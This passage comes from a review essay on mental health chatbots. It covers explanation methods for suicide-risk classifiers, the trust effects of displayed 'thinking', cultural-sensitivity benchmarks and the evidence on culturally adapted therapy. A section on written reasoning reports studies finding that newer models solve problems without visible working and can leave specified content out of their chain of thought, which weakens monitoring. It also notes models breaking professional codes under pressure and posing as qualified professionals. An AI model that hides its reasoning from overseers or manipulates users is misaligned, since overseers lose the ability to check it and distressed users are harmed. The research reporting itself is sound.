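"Goodbye" also gets 0.3, and the two credits plus the starting score of 0.1 add up to 0.7. The credits and starting score always add up to the whole score, a guarantee that no written explanation has. But the credits don't show that either word alone would hardly have changed the score, which a counsellor would want to know. The exact calculation is impractical for long messages, since 50 words have more than a quadrillion combinations, so the software usually estimates the credits.

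Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, applied SHAP to chats from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. They trained a classifier on 1,011 sessions and tested it on 337. It labelled each session as not suicidal, showing suicidal thoughts, or showing a more advanced stage such as planning. The classifier scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for an older method. It almost never mistook a suicidal session for a non-suicidal one, but it was worse at telling the two suicidal categories apart. It found 72% of the advanced sessions, and 69% of the sessions it labelled as advanced were in fact advanced.

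The highlights mostly made sense. Negations, absolute terms, words about the self and expressions of low self-esteem raised the risk scores, which matches earlier research on how suicidal people write. For privacy reasons, the paper shows the highlights on invented sessions.

One of these sessions shows how easily a highlight can be misread. A girl writes that her boyfriend has broken up with her, and misspells the German phrase. The classifier gave the misspelled words little weight. Thomas and colleagues first take this as a sign that typing errors don't disrupt the classifier, but in their limitations they write that the invented session shows the classifier doesn't fully capture misspelled language. The highlight is compatible with both readings, but the second is more worrying because the breakup may be the most important thing in the conversation.

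When the classifier gave a high probability of suicidal thoughts or planning, the true rate was even higher, and Thomas and colleagues say it needs recalibration before clinical use. They evaluated its predictions but did not test whether the highlights helped counsellors make better decisions.

The highlighted words can only show what affects the classifier's score, not what causes distress. *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19* describes using SHAP and a similar method on Reddit posts to find keywords that "trigger suicidal ideation", but someone who is already suicidal may use those words. Removing them from the post would lower the score without making the person any safer.

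### The model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than a reason added afterwards, because only text that comes before the answer can influence it. But much of the model's computation for each token never appears as text, so the model can reach an answer without writing down how.

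In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers could read AI systems' chains of thought to catch those that intend to misbehave. They warned that the method would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile.

Their warning looks well founded. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning showed. This was reassuring because a model with little control over the text can't easily hide things from a reader. By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model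 lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar view from its own tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

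One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

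These tests measured what models can do, and the test on leaving things out explicitly instructed them to do so. The results don't show how often a mental health chatbot's written reasoning misrepresents how it chose its replies, but they weaken the case for trusting that reasoning. If a model can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing anything down, it can probably choose to ask a user about sleep without doing so either, and any reasoning it writes first may have little to do with the choice.

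Developers learn very little from kind intentions in the text, but they should still read it because it may contain something to investigate, such as a plan to keep a lonely user talking.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

Researchers seldom check whether explanations help anyone. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) included a study with people. They used keywords to pick out papers that might include such a study and may have missed some, but even several times as many would be a small share.

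*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chatbot's explanation can influence people without being true. In the experiment, 234 American adults described two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about a difficult feeling. Before each reply, one group saw five seconds of "thinking" about being supportive and empathetic, a second saw thinking about expert knowledge, and a third saw none. This thinking came from a separate prompt and played no part in the replies, which were generated with the same prompt in all three groups.

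People who saw the expert thinking rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 among those who saw none. The supportive thinking raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6. Ratings of competence and the wish to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly. One participant said the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the chatbot was GPT-4o with a general prompt and no library of sources to consult.

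The five-second wait may explain part of the effect, since the third group didn't have it and some participants took the pause as a sign of effort. Some people expected a thoughtful, personal answer after reading the display and were disappointed by the basic suggestion that followed. Each conversation consisted of a single reply, so the study can't show whether the extra trust would last over a week of use.

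Similar displays raised a mental health chatbot's perceived empathy by 14.7% in an earlier experiment with 188 participants, which Cox and colleagues cite. The chatbot showed brief inner reflections, such as "That makes me sad", before its reply. Users might find this comforting, but it doesn't help them judge the chatbot's advice, and they could easily take it as a report of real sadness.

Cox and colleagues describe a loan approval experiment in which explaining an AI's recommendations in conversation increased people's understanding and trust more than conventional explanations did, but also made them over-rely on the recommendations. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, link such over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a system better than they do.

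In one study, 140 older adults judged a voice assistant's explanations in illustrated scenarios. Participants preferred an agreeable manner whether the explanation drew on past conversations or on live data from the home. An agreeable manner is easy to produce and does not indicate whether the evidence behind an explanation is sound.

These results support the warning from Pendse and colleagues against presenting a model's reasoning to distressed users as authoritative. However, the experiments did not require participants to be in severe distress, and a loan decision is very different from a decision to stop taking an antidepressant.

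Some designs may encourage more scrutiny. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which people could inspect and edit a model's reasoning, which gave them a greater sense of control and made them more aware of its assumptions. The chatbot Mia similarly lists its working assumptions, which users can correct. In another study, people were more satisfied with references after a reply than with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation, although this doesn't show that anyone checked the references.

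Trust alone is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps. A better trial would give people good advice and some bad advice, all on harmless topics, and count how often they follow each kind with and without an explanation. If the explanation makes people follow both more often, it has only made the chatbot more persuasive.

### Explanations worth requiring now

The safest explanations to require are ones developers can write or check without relying on the language model. A chatbot can display fixed text saying that it is a program and can't send help. For sensitive questions, such as those about suicide, a clinician can write a short reason for asking in advance, and the software can show it with the question. When the chatbot states a clinical fact from its library, the software can show the passage and its source. These explanations are inexpensive to provide, and outsiders can verify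 them.

Explanations are harder to get right for general-purpose chatbots, because nobody can prepare reasons for every question they might ask. It would be reasonable to require them to justify sensitive questions with facts about health and to avoid unsupported claims about their own motives. For example, "Sleep often changes in depression" is a better reason for asking about sleep than "I could tell you were struggling." If the user asks for the chatbot's real reason, it could answer, "I can tell you why people usually ask this, but I can't be sure what led me to it."

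When software flags a user as at risk, it should show the human reviewer the messages that led to the flag, with enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them. Software can check that every quotation matches what the user wrote. It should add word highlights and percentages only after a trial shows that counsellors make better decisions with them.

Regulators should not require chatbots to show users their written reasoning, and there is even less reason for chatbots to display feelings. Both can raise trust without reliably explaining the reply. It would be more useful to require developers to keep the reasoning, with strict privacy protection, so that investigators can read it after someone is harmed. Investigators would need to treat it as one piece of evidence and rerun the model with parts of the conversation changed to find out which parts affected the reply.

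## What cultural sensitivity means and how models score on it

Suppose two women in Chengdu, Fang and Jing, each tell a chatbot that they lost their jobs in March and are always tired, and ask whether to see a doctor. Fang mentioned earlier that she never makes a big decision without her father-in-law. Jing mentioned that she moved across the city so that her parents would stop deciding things for her. A good reply to Fang might suggest how to raise the subject with her father-in-law. Jing would rather know whether she can see a doctor without her parents finding out.

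Cultural sensitivity means noticing which cultural norms a user follows or rejects and fitting the reply to them, rather than assuming them from nationality. Good translation is not enough for this, since Fang and Jing both read Chinese, but the same advice, even perfectly translated, would fail one of them. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models with people in the United States, Mexico and Chile, and suggests that a Spanish-language service may express emotion less appropriately for Latin American users than an English-language one.

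Facts about a country don't solve the problem either. Many Chinese families consult their elders, but that doesn't show whether Fang or Jing wants to. A model that applied this fact to both women would be stereotyping them, as would one that assumed every adult decides alone, although developers who decide alone themselves may not notice the second stereotype.

### How CCBench builds its users

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell users like Fang and Jing apart. It covers six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. For each, it lists values, such as family duty, and health-related norms that depend on those values, such as involving relatives in medical decisions. The lists come from Mosaica, an online collection of cultural profiles.

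Each simulated user either holds a value (+1) or does not (−1), at random. The user's position on a norm is the average of the values behind it:

norm score = sum of the related values / number of related values

A user with a positive score follows the norm, and one with a negative score avoids it. A user who scores zero is neutral, and the norm doesn't count in the test. The Chinese norm about elders depends on a single value, so Fang would score +1 and Jing −1. The Afghan norm of deferring to a male relative depends on two values, family duty and religious adherence. A user who holds the first but not the second scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0.

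This is better than treating everyone from a country alike, but it is a crude model of a person. A man who has no interest in religion but leaves every medical decision to his father would get a neutral score from the formula. Random values can also produce combinations that hardly exist in real life.

The benchmark has ten users per culture. GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations for each user, and a filter removed any statement of where the user came from. Users directly mention practices such as deferring to elders, but a norm such as reluctance to disagree appears only in how they write. Each model answered 52 real questions from health forums for each of the 60 users, giving 3,120 answers per model. For every norm that a user followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 described how a reply should accommodate the user's preference, then checked whether the reply did.

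### Why GPT-5.2 scored 0.115

The follow rate is how often replies accommodate norms that users follow. The avoid rate is how often they respect a user's rejection of a norm. With the earlier conversations available, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.0672 / 0.582 ≈ 0.115

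An ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean stays much closer to the lower rate, so a model can't score well by treating everybody like Jing.

GPT-5.2 respected users' rejection of a norm about half the time (the avoid rate) but almost never accommodated a norm they followed. Its avoid rate was already 0.473 when it received only the question, with no information about the user, and the earlier conversations raised the rate by only 0.044. Varadarajan and colleagues describe the avoid rate as resistance to stereotypes, but it mostly reflects that the model's usual advice happened to suit people who reject these norms.

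| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.035 | 0.473 | 0.036 |
| Earlier conversations as well | 0.065 | 0.517 | 0.115 |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 0.103 | 0.525 | 0.172 |
| The user's norms, stated outright | 0.222 | 0.509 | 0.309 |

The top row shows the published score, but the formula gives 0.065 for those two rates. The earlier conversations may therefore have helped less than the published scores suggest.

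Compared with giving it conversations alone, telling GPT-5.2 to look for cultural cues raised its score by about half, and stating the norms outright nearly tripled it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, from 0.088 with conversations alone to 0.172 with the instruction and 0.318 with the norms. The instruction helped DeepSeek-R1 and Llama much less. Qwen 3.5 got worse because, with the extra context, it often wrote long reasoning and never produced an answer.

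Stating the norms also lowered the avoid rate of all five models, from 0.460 to 0.277 for DeepSeek-R1. Mentioning a norm may make a model more likely to apply it, even when the model is told in the same instructions that this user rejects it. A developer who gave a chatbot a list of Chinese customs could improve its answers for Fang but worsen them for Jing.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Even when the norms were stated outright, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22% of the ones users followed. This low score is probably due partly to the model and partly to flaws in the test. The Chinese list, for example, includes reluctance to donate organs and avoiding appointments on dates that contain a 4, and a sensible answer to a question about a rash would mention neither. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 judged relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but it is hard to think of a health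 question that is relevant to so many. They also didn't test human clinicians, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

The automated judge is a bigger weakness. On a sample of 50 replies, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while they agreed with each other 74% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues call the scoring a "robust proxy" for human judgement, which is too generous, since random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. With a judge this unreliable, a rise in the follow rate from 0.065 to 0.103 could easily mean very little. The gap between the follow and avoid rates is more credible because it is far larger and appeared in all five models. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and checklists and graded all the replies, including its own, which may have helped it get the highest score among models that saw the conversations.

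Only one of the benchmark's 12 health topics is mental health, and all the users are simulated. The models are also ageing. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 from earlier that year, and the Llama model from 2024. The benchmark is good evidence that these models tended to ignore norms that users had told them about, but a poor guide to how often today's best chatbots do so.

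### Bodily and emotional symptoms

Culture also affects how people describe suffering. An idiom of distress is a phrase or bodily complaint that people in a culture commonly use to express suffering. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) gives the Nepali example *man dukheko*, roughly "heart-mind pain". The phrase has spiritual, social and bodily meanings, which are lost when a clinician or program records it as depression.

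A chatbot can misread such phrases in two opposite ways. It may take a complaint about tiredness literally and recommend an earlier bedtime to someone in despair, or it may treat the tiredness only as a sign of emotional distress and miss anaemia.

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reflect the frequent clinical finding that depressed people in East Asia report more bodily symptoms, such as fatigue and pain, while those in Western countries report more emotional ones. In one study it cites, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians.

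The researchers told each model to consider a person with depression from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia. The model then chose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, of which five were bodily. They defined alignment with the clinical findings as:

alignment = P(bodily symptom | Eastern person) − P(bodily symptom | Western person)

If a model picked bodily symptoms 45% of the time for people from the three Eastern countries and 40% for the others, its alignment would be +0.05. Any positive number counted as a match.

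With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of symptoms matched. A model that ignored nationality and varied only by chance would match roughly half the time, so most models seem to have leaned slightly in the wrong direction. But the differences were mostly tiny, typically 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction when models could pick three or five symptoms.

Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi improved alignment in 15 of the 30 combinations, again no better than chance. DeepSeek's improvement was statistically significant, while GPT-4o did worse in every case. The models consistently chose some symptoms more than others, regardless of the person's country. In English, they chose tiredness about 62% of the times it was an option, and low mood 59%. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts, perhaps because safety training discourages the subject.

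#### Is nationality a fair stand-in for culture?

Sakai and colleagues used nationality as a proxy for culture because the clinical studies did, and they acknowledge that this hides differences within countries. A more serious problem is that a model could do well on this test by assuming that a Japanese user's depression shows up as bodily symptoms, which cultural sensitivity rules out. Even in the Malaysian study, 40% of the Chinese patients did not present with bodily symptoms.

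The clinical pattern is also less stable than the test requires. Sakai and colleagues note that it depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. A patient may mention headaches when a doctor asks an open question and then tick "hopeless" on a form.

They suggest that chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries. Asking every user about both bodily symptoms and mood would be safer. A more informative test would give a model a message about headaches and poor sleep and check whether it asks about mood as well as physical causes. The test should also use newer models, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the other four were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released between early 2024 and early 2025.

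### Mood phrases in 11 Indian languages

In *Lost without translation* (2025), Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 247 phrases that people in India might use to describe their mood, in 11 languages including English. Each phrase described one of four states: depression, ordinary mood, elated mania, or mania with irritability and distress. The researchers converted the phrases into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so phrases with similar meanings should have similar numbers. They had a program sort the embeddings into four groups and checked whether the groups matched the four states.

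| Form of the phrases | Score (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Original language, Indian scripts | 0.002 |
| Original language, Roman letters | 0.003 |
| English, translated by an Indian translation service | 0.114 |
| English, translated by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.601 |
| English, translated by bilingual psychiatrists | 0.616 |
| The psychiatrists' English, translated into Chinese | 0.671 |

The program assigned the right mood to 31% of the phrases in Indian scripts. Labelling every phrase as depression would have worked about as well, since 75 of the 247 were. The Chinese result is probably due to the strength of the Chinese embedding model the researchers used.

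Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot represent mood directly from Indian languages, but their own results count against such a broad claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the phrases almost as usefully as bilingual psychiatrists did, which it could hardly have done without representing what the phrases meant. The embedding models failed, but the test may have been unfair to them. A program that sorts phrases in several languages into four groups may group them by language, such as Bengali or Hindi, rather than by mood. Translation removes the difference in language. Grouping the phrases within one language at a time would show how much that difference mattered.

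The failure could still affect chatbot users, because programs that retrieve passages from a library often find them by comparing embeddings. A Kannada speaker who writes that she is very upset could receive a passage meant for somebody else, even if the language model interpreted her message correctly.

The phrases are also weaker evidence about idioms of distress than the study suggests. Mental health professionals supplied most of them by recalling how patients talk. Many are ordinary statements, such as the Khasi for "I'm alright". A model that can sort those may still misunderstand a phrase like *man dukheko*.

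### How well models work in other languages

Models can often recognise depression in social media posts written in languages other than English. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The task was to label each post for depression or suicidal thoughts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's F1 scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 out of 1. Some smaller models did far worse, with Ministral 8B scoring 0.21 on the Spanish posts.

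Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back, and report that scores usually fell by an amount that varied with the language. But their tables show that, with step-by-step prompts, the two best models' scores fell by the same amount on all eight collections, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Translation is very unlikely to lower scores so evenly across Arabic, Thai and Portuguese, so these results need checking before anyone relies on them. The results on the original posts don't have this problem, but both models date from 2024.

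A model's score also depends on who labelled the posts. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) criticises earlier work for often assuming a single standard of distress, when communities may read the same post differently.

#### Ranking patients by severity

Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, took 12 simulated patients written in English and changed only their nationality and language. The patients then talked with a simulated therapist in English, Mandarin, Bengali or Hindi. Five models read pairs of patients' conversations and judged which patient was more depressed. This table leaves out ties.

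| Model | English | Mandarin | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 92% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 91% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98% | 85% | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 80% | 71% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 76% | 45% | 65% |

Every model did best in English. The two stronger models could still rank most of the Bengali patients, so those conversations must have contained usable signs of severity, many of which the small models evidently missed. This matters because small models appeal to services with little money, since they are cheap and can run on an organisation's own computers.

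Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language of an English-language persona may not be enough to create a valid simulated patient from another country. The simulated Bengali patient still has the life history and symptoms written for an American. Good performance on such patients would therefore not show that a model understands how depressed people in Dhaka talk.

#### Newer tests

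The language gap appears smaller in newer and larger models. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that includes emotional support, found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several other recent models were relatively stable in Hindi. Llama 3.1 8B and an even smaller Llama model dropped sharply in Urdu. The benchmark uses children's questions, so it is only indirect evidence about adults in distress.

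*EMPATH* (2026) is closer to what the field needs because it tests the safety of whole emotional-support systems, including the software around the model, in multi-turn conversations. The conversations are in Mexican Spanish, where idioms, indirect signs of distress and crisis services all differ from those in English.

### Local services and professional rules

A chatbot should make some assumptions based on where a user is. If she is in Brisbane, her location determines which crisis line she can call and which laws apply to her, but the chatbot can't infer from it how she feels about family involvement.

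*PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models against 392 principles from Australian guidelines for psychologists and psychiatrists. Although the prompts for the open-ended questions specified an Australian context, nearly all the models still referred to American organisations or services, including a suicide helpline that only works in the United States. Giving out that number is much worse than a cultural slip, because someone in crisis may call it, fail to get through and not try another.

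Training for mental health work didn't fix these problems. Four of the five specialised models gave a smaller share of ethical answers than the general models they were built on, and in one case the share fell from 85% to 65%. Some models also presented themselves as qualified professionals.

These are small, fairly old models. None has more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the general models date from 2023 or 2024. Shen and colleagues chose them because no larger specialised models were available. The results apply best to organisations that build their own systems from small open models.

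*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language benchmark that includes more recent models. Its 1,058 scenarios are based on 106 principles from Chinese law and professional codes. A simulated user pressed each of nine models to break the relevant principle, for example by demanding that the model decide whether she should leave her partner.

| Model | Violation in first reply | Violation at any point in up to 15 replies |
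|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| SoulChat | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| ChatCounselor | 66.7% | 94.1% |

Being made in China gave a model no obvious advantage in following Chinese rules. Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, broke more of them than either OpenAI model, although its size and age may explain this better than where it was made. The two models at the bottom of the table specialise in mental health support, so specialisation did not help either.

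The right-hand column greatly overstates what ordinary users would see, because before each message the program tested different kinds of pressure and favored those most likely to cause a violation. When it chose the pressure at random, Qwen3 32B's overall rate was 31% instead of 56%. The automated judge agreed with experts on 87% of the conversations they checked, a much higher rate than in CCBench.

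Neither benchmark measures cultural sensitivity in the full sense, because a model could know every Australian and Chinese rule and still give Fang and Jing the same advice.

### Does asking for cultural sensitivity invite stereotypes?

One risk of telling a model to consider culture is that it may start explaining people by their cultural group. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes do this even without being told to consider culture.

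One study added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of 1,307 social media posts, most of which expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and left the rest of each post unchanged. Six models replied to every version. Since the posts never linked the identity to the distress, any such link in a reply came from the model.

In one case, a person posted about being worried about rent. When the post began "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned "financial worries". When it began "I'm an immigrant", the same part of the reply mentioned "your immigration status". Such a reply sounds sympathetic, and a reader who saw only one version would probably find nothing wrong with it.

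Attributing distress to a person's identity was uncommon overall but frequent for some groups. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model, attributed immigrants' distress to their being immigrants in 14% of replies to one collection of suicidal posts and 34% of replies to a collection of self-harm posts. When posts showed distress without suicidal content, the six models together gave this kind of explanation 5.8% of the time for marginalised identities and 0.3% for majority ones. The models' recognition of suicide risk and their references to crisis services barely changed, so a conventional safety test would have missed the problem.

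Goel and colleagues point out that an explanation may be true even if the post doesn't support it. Some immigrants who worry about rent also worry about their immigration status. But the model had no evidence of this, and a user in crisis may not have the energy to correct it.

The finding seems to contradict CCBench, where models ignored culture instead of overusing it. The results may differ because CCBench's users mention practices and preferences but never name their group, while the users in this study name only their group. If this explanation is right, models rely too much on group labels and too little on what people say they want. The two studies used different models and questions, so a proper test would give the same model both kinds of information.

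Goel and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, developed with a clinician, that told models how to acknowledge what users disclosed and assess their safety. It cut unsupported explanations to below 1% and increased references to crisis services. But the models also mentioned identity less overall, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding the subject. That would be a poor result for a user whose distress does come from racism at work.

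The better answer to the critic is that a chatbot can ask users about their preferences. Clinicians have long done this. The Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of questions for psychiatric assessment, invites patients to explain the problem in their own terms. A chatbot could ask both Fang and Jing, "Is there anyone you'd like to involve in this decision, or anyone you'd prefer not to know?" The question assumes nothing about Chinese families and would suit a user in Manchester equally well.

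A chatbot can't always find out what users think by asking them, though. CCBench's Burmese profile describes people who say "yes" to show they are listening or to avoid seeming rude, and its Afghan profile describes people who politely agree to a treatment they don't intend to follow. If a chatbot asks such people whether a plan suits them, they will say yes. It would do better to offer two real alternatives or ask what might make the plan difficult, so that users can object without contradicting the chatbot.

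### When fitting a norm could do harm

Suppose Fang later writes that her husband hits her and that her father-in-law has told her to keep it in the family. A chatbot that has learned to involve her father-in-law in decisions might advise her to talk to him again. That advice would fit everything she had said about her family, but it could put her in danger.

Several norms in CCBench could do harm if a chatbot simply went along with them, such as hiding a serious diagnosis to protect the family's reputation, delaying care until symptoms disrupt daily life, and stopping medication as soon as one feels better. The benchmark gives higher scores to replies that accommodate these norms when the user follows them. Accommodation can be harmless, as when the chatbot explains to someone who usually stops early why this medicine needs the full course. But the overall score doesn't distinguish this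 from telling the user that stopping is fine, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better reply for the user.

There is also evidence that models can absorb harmful attitudes along with a language. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B the same material in English and Chinese. On questionnaires about mental illness, both models generally gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese. On a five-point scale of shame about seeking help, GPT-4o scored 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

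The models' practical judgements also changed with the language. Qwen3 recognised 55% of stigmatising conversations in English but only 44% in Chinese. When the models rated depression in social media posts, GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same in both languages, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

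The Chinese texts were translations, and GPT-4o is an old model, so current chatbots may behave differently. The shift matches research on stigma in East Asia, but Xu and Hu can't prove that cultural attitudes in the training text caused it. If they did, the models in a sense fitted the culture better in Chinese by treating depression as less serious, and a benchmark that rewarded resemblance to average local attitudes would count this as success.

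A workable rule is to let cultural norms shape a chatbot's wording, how directly it raises a subject, and which relatives it suggests involving, but not whether a person in danger gets help. Norms shouldn't lead it to play down violence or a risk of suicide. With Fang, the chatbot could say that the violence isn't her fault, ask whether she is safe and whether anyone else reads her messages, and tell her about confidential services nearby. It should take her fear of disgrace seriously, since she may lose her home or her relatives' support if she speaks out.

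It also shouldn't order her to leave. She knows more than the chatbot does about what her husband might do, and leaving without a plan can be dangerous.

One objection to this rule is that developers, many of them in the United States, would decide which norms count as harmful. This is a real risk, because a developer who sees every decision made with elders as oppression would fail Fang well before she mentioned any violence. But concern for a person's safety, privacy and right to choose is not uniquely Western. Wang and colleagues found protections for dignity and privacy in Chinese mental health law, and their benchmark treats making a decision for the user as a violation. Developers could decide where accommodation should stop by drawing on local laws and professional codes like these and by consulting local clinicians and people who have lived through such situations.

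Codes won't settle every case. A user who is under no threat may sincerely want her father-in-law to decide whether she takes an antidepressant. The chatbot can respect that choice while making sure she knows what the treatment does and that she is free to see the doctor alone. If she then says he would be furious if she went alone, the chatbot should ask about her safety before it suggests involving him again.

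## Adapting a chatbot to a culture

Even a chatbot that asks users about their preferences has to start with a language, some examples and an idea of what counts as getting better. Cultural adaptation means choosing these in advance to suit a particular group. Psychotherapists have done this for decades, so there is far more evidence about adapted therapy than about adapted chatbots.

### Surface and deep changes

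Surface adaptation changes what people can see or hear. *An Online Mindfulness Intervention for International Students* gives language, music, food and clothing as examples. Deep adaptation addresses beliefs about the causes of illness, family obligations and how people recover.

For *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme*, Heim, Burchert and colleagues (2024) made a surface and a deep adaptation of Step-by-Step, a self-help app for depression, for Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany. For the surface version, they translated the app and revised it after users commented on the text and pictures. Earlier research had found that people in this group often saw suffering as fate that a person has to endure, so the deep version added Albanian expressions for distress, an exercise about such beliefs, and a task about how using the app might benefit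 the user's family or community.

Translation can also raise questions about the goals of therapy. Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues (2016, *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions*) point out that Chinese has no term for "assertiveness", which CBT often teaches. A translator can find a phrase for it, but someone still has to decide whether speaking up to one's father, for example, is a sensible goal.

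### How much adaptation helps

Hall and colleagues pooled 78 studies with almost 14,000 participants, nearly all of them people of colour. Adapted treatments beat the alternatives by 0.67 on average. This measure, called g, is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. It depends heavily on the alternative:

| Alternative to the adapted treatment | Studies | Advantage (g) |
|---|---|---|
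| No treatment | 34 | 0.81 |
| Other care, without a manual | 25 | 0.60 |
| A different treatment, with a manual | 10 | 0.45 |
| The same treatment, unadapted | 9 | 0.52 |

Only the bottom row isolates the effect of adaptation, and it draws on just nine studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.90, so the benefit could be slight or very large. There were also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Hall and colleagues calculated that it would take 1,055 more studies showing no effect to make the overall result negligible. But the overall result includes 34 comparisons with no treatment, so this is little reassurance about the nine studies of adaptation.

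Other estimates are similar or lower. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which adapted therapy beat unadapted therapy by 0.32. In *Cultural challenges for adapting behavioral intervention frameworks*, Fischer, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found an average effect across 24 meta-analyses equivalent to about half a standard deviation, but it was unclear whether more extensive adaptation helped more.

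The newest meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026), found that adapted CBT reduced anxiety, but its effect on depression was not statistically significant. Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care or a waiting list, so the benefit for anxiety may come mostly from CBT rather than from the cultural adaptation.

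*Effectiveness of psychotherapy* (2025) found no indication that therapy works less well in non-Western cultures. This weakens the case for adaptation, although some of the therapies the paper covers had probably been adapted already. Adaptation most likely adds a modest benefit to treatments that would have helped anyway.

#### Apps and online programmes

The evidence for digital treatments is weaker. *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* describes a review of 55 studies of adapted mental health programmes. None of the studies compared the adapted version with the original. In another review of 13 health promotion trials, adapted programmes did better than the alternatives only at increasing physical activity. Nine of the 13 trials tested programmes with only surface changes.

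Tandon, Biswas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 trials in *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*. They concluded that deep adaptation with local participation was consistently associated with dropout below 11%, and surface adaptation with dropout of up to 56%. Their own table does not show a consistent link. Native clinicians and community reviewers helped design a programme for American Indian and Alaska Native people, but 49% of its participants dropped out. The 56% figure comes from a sleep course for international students, and the course's developers had changed the content and examples as well as the language.

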